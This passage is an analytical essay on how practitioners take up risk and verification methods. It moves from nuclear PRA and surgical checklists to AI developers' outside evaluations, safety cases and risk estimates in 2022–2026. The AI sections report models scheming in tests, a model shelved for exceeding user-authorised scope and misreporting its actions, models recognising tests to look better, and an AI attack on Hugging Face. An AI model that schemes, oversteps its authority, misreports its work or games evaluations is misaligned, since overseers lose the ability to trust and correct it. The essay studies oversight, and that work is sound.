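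A small amount of control can make a large difference. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues had 288 people, mostly young adults, predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They offered a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average:

| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
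| Nothing | 32% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

People in the last group moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. Both groups with some control forecast more accurately than the group with none, because more of them used the model. In a later experiment, the amount of control people had hardly affected whether they chose to use the model.

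The NRC gave reactor engineers similar control by keeping the traditional safety rules alongside PRA. But unlimited control can defeat the purpose of the new method. NASA let its project teams choose which risks to include in their confidence analyses, and the OCO-2 team left out the risk that its rocket would fail.

Reviews of the wider research also suggest that aversion depends on the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies covering 82,078 people. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for individual treatment. Otherwise they avoided it. The CIA analysts who regarded every coup as unique would not meet the second condition. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found only a small average aversion among consumers, and attribute part of it to experimental design. However, consumers have no professional status to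 lose, so these results are weak evidence about engineers and analysts at work.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that professions adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them and they are too weak to refuse. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed formal cost-benefit analysis while defending its dams and waterways against rival agencies and hostile companies. French state engineers also made such calculations, but they had enough prestige to keep more discretion. In 1853 British actuaries told a parliamentary committee that only expert judgement, not a fixed formula, could show whether an insurer was sound.

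Porter's theory fits the Atomic Energy Commission, which ordered the Reactor Safety Study when other agencies and critics would no longer take its word. It also fits the CIA, where secrecy protects analysts from outsiders and they still write mostly in words rather than numbers. Apostolakis likewise thought that an industry's progress with PRA depended on how heavily the government regulated it. But the theory does not explain Amazon, whose engineers took up TLA+ without outside pressure.

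Rules that satisfy outsiders are not always more accurate. In *Challenges to the Acceptance of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, Bier (1999) suggested that analysts might use standard starting probabilities to rely less on personal judgement. This would make studies easier to compare, but a standard figure may be wrong for a particular plant.

### Fear of blame

If people resist new methods to avoid blame, resistance should be strongest when a method tests their own promises. The histories partly support this. Microsoft showed little interest in accurate forecasts of its own deadlines, while Koch Industries' prediction market, which mostly covered outside events, was popular. But Koch also had more to gain from its forecasts, so blame may not explain the difference.

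The CIA's Bayesian panels provide more direct evidence. Analysts manipulated their figures much less after the coordinators took the names off the charts.

Blame can also encourage people to adopt a method. An engineer who uses an unfamiliar method before an accident takes a personal risk, but after an accident the people who ignored the method have more to explain. One official told Samotin and colleagues that it generally takes "a real big mess or problem like a 9/11" before people look for other sources.

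### Results that no decision depends on

The fifth explanation accounts best for methods that people used without openly resisting them. Contractors drew PERT diagrams for the Polaris missile, NASA calculated the Shuttle's odds of failure, and thousands of intelligence staff traded on a classified prediction market, but these methods changed few decisions. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, probabilistic risk assessment became routine after 1998, when plant owners could use it to get permission to relax a requirement.

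One official Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that a few stories of forecasts changing a senior policymaker's decision would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. Another suggested putting some crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want the same influence.

Saying that practitioners neglected a method because no decision depended on it can be circular, since it may just restate that they neglected it. The explanation is useful only if somebody can name, before the method is introduced, a decision that its results could change.

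### Compulsory checklists in surgery

If practitioners see no reason to use a method, a government can order them to. Surgical checklists are a good test of such orders because hospitals record deaths. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items and is meant to improve communication and make care more consistent.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks. By 2014 nearly 6,000 hospitals worldwide were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

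From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist, covering more than 215,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes.

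The Ontario data are consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, so the checklist may have helped, but they are not consistent with a fall of nearly half, as in the 2009 study. Ontario's many low-risk day operations do not explain the difference. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate went from 1.71% to 1.58%, and the starting rate was close to that of the 2009 study.

The 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed, and the result was based on about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it.

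Ontario's staff may also have filled in the form without doing what it asked. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, but such records can be misleading. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* reports what researchers saw on video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating theatre in 2021. Staff completed 47% of the checklist items, while the medical records showed 89%.

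The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape blamed a lack of training and support, in an interview with AHRQ PSNet. But 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used an educational programme or other special measure, though some of these may have been brief. Training also does not guarantee a benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including an American study of 6,935 patients. Surgical teams in that study received training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths did not fall.

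### Six predictions

These predictions should apply to any new method of verification, risk assessment or forecasting.

1. Practitioners will act on specific, fixable faults before they accept a total risk figure. Reactor owners were correcting weaknesses in their plants years before the NRC used changes in total risk to relax rules. An industry that set limits on the total first, and only later started fixing the faults, would contradict this.
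2. Use will grow more in the five years after an accident, a costly failure or a new legal duty than in the five years after a study that shows the method works. Three Mile Island, Challenger and the Pentium bug fit this pattern. The surgical checklist does not, because hospitals adopted it quickly after one promising study. Several more cases like that would refute the prediction.
3. A method that lets practitioners drop an existing test or requirement will become routine sooner than one that only adds work. The prediction fails if both kinds spread equally fast among similar organisations.
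4. If a rule requires a method but no approval, budget or design depends on the results, official records will greatly overstate its real use. An audit can test this by comparing the records with direct observation, as the video study did. Close agreement would count against the prediction.
5. More practitioners will use a method if they can adjust its results within set limits than if they have to accept them unchanged. The experimental evidence comes mostly from students, so a trial in which working engineers or analysts made the same choice either way would be a serious blow.
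6. Use will collapse within about three years of the main champion's departure unless the method has its own office, a secure budget or a rule behind it. The percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency and Google's first prediction market both faded this way. Methods that survived without any such support would contradict this.

The evidence for these predictions is limited. It comes from only nine cases, which are not independent, since most are American and two involve NASA. The cases are also hand-picked, and they over-represent methods that caused a dispute, because disputes leave records. The predictions came from these cases, so only new cases can test them.

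The selection also favours methods that somebody still defends. Methods that practitioners rightly abandoned tend to disappear from the literature, which makes resistance look like a delay before acceptance. NASA's decision to drop PERT in 1967 and risk analysts' refusal to use dubious models of software failure both seem sensible, but few people write histories of such decisions.

A fairer test would start with every method an agency tried in a given period. For example, a researcher could check how many of the forecasting programmes that the Pentagon's research agency and IARPA started between 2008 and 2018 were accurate and useful enough to justify their cost. If few were, the officials who let nearly all of them end were mostly right.

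## How AI developers took up outside testing, 2022 to 2026

AI developers accepted tests of their models for dangerous abilities much more quickly than programmers accepted proofs of program correctness or intelligence analysts accepted numerical probabilities. In 2022 no company had published a policy that tied its decisions to such tests. By late 2026 outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to let four organisations in. The companies have resisted mainly over what evaluators may see and publish.

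### Who wanted the tests

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, to inform decisions about it. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into a well-protected computer network. Alignment tests check for misbehaviour that nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has been one of the main advocates of outside testing. It estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and reported in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Its *Scheming research* describes tests of six leading models in December 2024, several of which could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. The British government's AI Security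 Institute, founded in 2023, also tests new models.

Safety teams inside the companies also wanted tests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's teams have tested each other's models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic explained that no single team could think of every useful scenario. The practitioners affected by testing are the researchers who train models, the product teams waiting to release them, and the executives who have to explain a delay.

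### Why capability tests spread quickly

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 after outside experts had spent months trying to make it misbehave. In 2025, outsiders tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computers.

Developers already compared models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Capability tests looked familiar because they work the same way, but test for more worrying abilities. Developers could also train a model as usual and test it afterwards, whereas formal verification required programmers to write a specification before the program.

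Developers also began using the scores to decide when a model needed more safeguards. From 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and others published safety policies that named the levels of ability at which they would add them, and by December 2025 METR had published a survey of what the policies had in common. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI applied its policy to its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That made it the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required the company to apply stronger safeguards.

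Such thresholds tie a test score to a decision, as the NRC's 1998 guide did for a risk estimate. But the NRC set limits for the plants it regulated, while AI companies write, interpret and revise their own.

### Model cards and error bars

AI practitioners have complied less with simpler requests when no decision depended on them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents stating what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Weixin Liang and colleagues later analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often. Fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the sections on limitations or evaluation, which a cautious user would need most.

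Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads. A good card may therefore benefit developers, but the benefit is small and comes after the model is finished.

Interviews suggest that tools for making AI systems fairer have similar problems. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners in 2019 and surveyed 267 more. Researchers had mostly offered ways to adjust algorithms, but many interviewees said their usual remedy was to collect better data. Michael Madaio and colleagues, who designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners in 2020, found that fairness work often depended on a few enthusiasts and had no regular place in a project. People who agree to such interviews probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do, so these problems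 may be worse among practitioners in general.

Error bars show how much of a test result could be due to chance. When NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for papers in 2019, researchers marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions. Some of those papers were theoretical and had no experiments, but probably not all of them.

Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 66. The standard error of each score is about 5 percentage points, and that of the difference is:

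√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

The gap of 6 points is smaller than its standard error, so the test does not show which model is better. An analyst would need about 500 tasks to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance, or fewer if they compared the two models task by task. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Evan Miller of Anthropic showed in 2024 that on some popular tests, where many questions concern the same passage of text, the true standard error can be more than three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

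Error bars matter when a company sets a threshold. A model that scores 45% on 100 tasks could easily have a true success rate above 50%, but a policy that takes effect at a score of 50% would not apply to it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been expected to launch in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and one of how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2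 Astra, in November.

This is the clearest public case of an alignment test stopping a release. The decision was easier because the tests compared two versions of the same product. If the old model exceeds its authority in 1% of tasks and the new one in 2%, a company can reject the new one without deciding what rate would be safe. Reactor owners likewise fixed specific faults long before anyone trusted the estimates of total risk.

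The timing probably mattered too. That summer OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, and a second failure would have been much harder to excuse. OpenAI also ran these tests itself and chose to announce the result. If a company released a model despite a bad result on a similar test, outsiders might never hear of it, so one public success does not show how often companies base release decisions on tests.

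### What outside evaluators may see and publish

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic began with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the unpublished material and report their conclusions.

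Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports. But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

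OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ from one assessor to another. Two of them published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
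|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company may redact | Some sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
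| Other limits | – | May not publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | May not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and gives its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

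The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them to customers, so the public will learn least about the models that could do the most damage. Delaying publication can have a similar effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers also wait to publish software flaws, because early publication would help attackers. But if assessors find that a company tested a model poorly, a delay may only mean that customers hear about it after the release.

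Critics said OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts them and is not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

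OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such work and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), where it announced that it and the consultancy Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why the pilot is narrower than what Altman had offered. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's decision to admit credible assessors voluntarily but insisted that the terms fell short of the pledge.

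Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they report to a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank does not choose them.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Evaluators gained access to Anthropic's evidence in stages. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In May METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material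 its evaluators had seen by then: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR did its next assessment at Anthropic itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

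METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
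| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR could not tell whether the last figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier models had been better than their scores suggested or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

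Readers can dispute the figures in the table, but METR based its conclusions mostly on other evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, and it described the redacted material as far as it could.

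Earlier redactions had mattered less. METR had removed some details from its 2025 report on GPT-5, but its researcher Sato said this did not affect the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that the companies had withheld nothing important to its findings except where stated. In the later assessment, METR examined how fast a company could improve its models and why, which is close to a trade secret.

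Even so, the assessment gave outsiders information they could not have learned from public tests. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the models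 it expected and its overall rate of progress. It did not attribute this to METR's review.

Liam Byrne, chair of a House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for Britain and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". By contrast, the Lewis panel could attack the Reactor Safety Study's square-root calculation in 1978 because the calculation was public.

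### The developers' objections

One objection to the tests is that they measure the wrong thing. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, and METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report was that such recognition could have weakened the alignment tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, adds that training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

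Studying how models behave in ordinary use, where they have less reason to suspect a test, could fix some of this. METR said it would have been less confident that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to count this as evidence, but it is limited, as the Shuttle's early flights were. By the 3/n rule, even 1,000 realistic trials without sabotage would be consistent with a sabotage rate as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases in a million tasks.

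Another objection is that the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A model that fails a hacking task with basic tools may succeed with better ones, so a score shows only the minimum a model can do. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and that more effort would probably have raised their scores. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received both early and final versions of o3. Both statements can be true, because assessors can receive a model without getting enough time to test it. The objection is a good reason to distrust a reassuring score, but the remedy is more time and better access, which the companies control.

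The objection that disclosure helps rivals is the hardest to answer, because it is partly true. Detailed figures on how Anthropic trains its models would help a competitor, and anyone who fears fast AI progress should not want every company to learn the fastest method. Cotra replies that companies also learn safety practices from each other's publications, since private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Outside scientists need the evidence to form their own view and judge whether the evaluators did good work. Cotra concedes that evaluators must accept some redactions, and that METR did not publish its prompts when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

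Cotra's reply is strongest for evidence about safeguards and weakest for evidence about training speed, which Anthropic withheld. A reader can accept the company's reason for withholding it and still object that the company alone decided what that reason covered. An official body could read a full report without passing it to competitors, since reactor manufacturers have long given the NRC designs that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information.

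## Safety cases, risk estimates and proofs for AI, 2023 to 2026

An evaluation shows what an AI model did in a test, but someone still has to decide what the result means for releasing or using the model. Since 2023 researchers have borrowed three methods for this from older fields of engineering: the safety case, the numerical risk estimate and the mathematical proof. AI companies now publish documents that work much like safety cases. They have done far less with risk estimates, and nobody appears to have proved that a large AI model will behave safely.

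### Where safety cases came from

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Their use spread after July 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for every offshore installation, and the government made this compulsory in 1992.

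Under detailed rules, an operator complies by meeting each requirement on the regulator's list. A safety case requires the operator to find the dangers of its own platform and show the regulator how it controls them. This suits new technology that no rule covers yet, but it means a company argues for the safety of its own product.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, written mostly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, which safety engineers call "paper safety". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the safety case had missed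 the design faults behind the fire.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

The British government's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and its staff published outlines of possible arguments, including one for showing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies.

DeepMind published one of the most detailed examples in 2025, about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument has two steps:

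1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly in tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

The argument does not depend on the model's aims, which are harder to establish than its abilities.

Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, but they judged it by the standards of a deployment decision. They found several gaps:

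- DeepMind did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any incident that costs more than $1 billion.
- The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind did not say what would make the conclusion invalid, although developers want some of the abilities it tested for, because they make a model more useful.
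- Nobody had shown that the model was trying its best in the tests.

The reviewers also disputed the first step, DeepMind's claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It took only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth. Their other example, a faulty program that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own $1 billion definition of severe harm.

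Both examples show that one bad change can get through ordinary checks, and a saboteur could make such a change. But both were accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur would go unnoticed. DeepMind needed evidence for its claim about employees, but the reviewers found only an analogy.

The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind could quickly add the missing definitions, but showing that the model lacks these abilities in real use is much harder. The reviewers argue that behavioural tests alone can never provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision. If they are right, most current safety cases for AI models would fail.

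### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes what it calls risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations. They concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was very low but not negligible, and published two reviews with it, one by colleagues and one by METR.

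METR agreed with the conclusion of the February 2026 report's section on AI automating research but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not do such research.

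The August 2026 report is the closest to a traditional safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, some with numbered sub-claims. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports it with four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
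|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |
| Overall claim | Very unlikely |

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment would each miss a misaligned model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, both will miss it one time in 100. But if half of the misses come from a shared cause, such as models that behave well whenever they suspect a test, both will miss it about one time in 20. Two backup pumps can also fail together from a shared cause. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

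According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. By reporting this, Anthropic did better than the Nimrod team, which left its open hazards out of view. But any argument made in those 11 months that relied on the filters running everywhere was wrong.

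Outside checking was still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

### What safety engineers and AI researchers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write theirs after training, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not just because they passed tests.

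The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers understand why turbine blades break, while AI developers often cannot say which training decision caused a behaviour. But developers make some decisions before any test that affect safety, such as whether to leave material on weapons out of the training data, and they could explain those in a safety case.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks. The Nimrod Review supports both sides. A better safety case might have revealed the fire hazard, but the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case already believed the aircraft was safe.

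Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to discourage such thinking. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Anthropic's risk reports are nonetheless similar to risk cases. A risk report can conclude that the risk has gone up, whereas a safety case is supposed to show that the system is safe enough.

### Estimating the risk in numbers

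Most AI companies set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that these thresholds measure only a source of danger. The harm also depends on who uses the model, how often they try to cause it and what defences they meet. The paper's approach comes largely from nuclear power. Murray and several co-authors work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes AI risk management.

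In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto and colleagues propose using broad probability bands instead of exact figures. Assessors who disagree compare their reasons and then revise their estimates.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated:

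annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given test problem. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, whose mean follows the formula the Polaris planners used for their schedules. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges to estimate the total.

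Good experts were hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single attack scenario, so the nine worked on only one. One expert predicted that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its starting value, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that value. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five different experts. On the one scenario that the human experts also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

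In the models' estimates, the AI systems of October 2025 already increased expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was consistently the most important. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

### A worked example: the risk of a deliberate epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, uses a test result to estimate an expected number of deaths. The paper considers only individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic with a known virus.

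Suppose a randomised trial found that help from an AI system raised the share of science graduates who could make an influenza virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%. Suppose also that a panel of security experts rated the plans the system helped graduates to write as satisfactory. Righetti estimates how this would change the risk if nobody added safeguards:

| | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
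| People able to make such a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if an epidemic happens | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The rows do not multiply exactly to the totals because the totals are medians from a computer simulation. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the additional people are less likely to attempt an attack than trained biologists are.

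The test measures one input, laboratory skill. Much of the uncertainty comes from how many biologists would want to do this and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, and no test of a model can measure either. With AI help, the 90% range for expected deaths is about 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

Righetti also assumes that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, and doubles the share of people willing to try among those who are not trained biologists. If that share stayed the same, the annual chance of an epidemic would be roughly 0.6% instead of 1.05%. Righetti found that raising skill or willingness alone had a limited effect, while raising both had a much larger one.

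Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimate. Their median was 8,000 expected deaths a year with AI help, up from 2,000 without it. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million and compares the increase with the $100 billion that OpenAI's safety policy uses to define severe harm:

- Righetti: 12,000 extra deaths × $8.75 million = $105 billion
- Reviewers: 6,000 extra deaths × $8.75 million = $52.5 billion

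The two figures differ by only a factor of two, and their ranges are far wider than that, but one is above OpenAI's threshold and the other is below it. The NRC has the same difficulty when its estimate and a plant owner's fall on opposite sides of a limit. Righetti's estimate is more useful for showing that safeguards should reduce both the number of capable people and the number willing to try.

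### Missing data and missing scenarios

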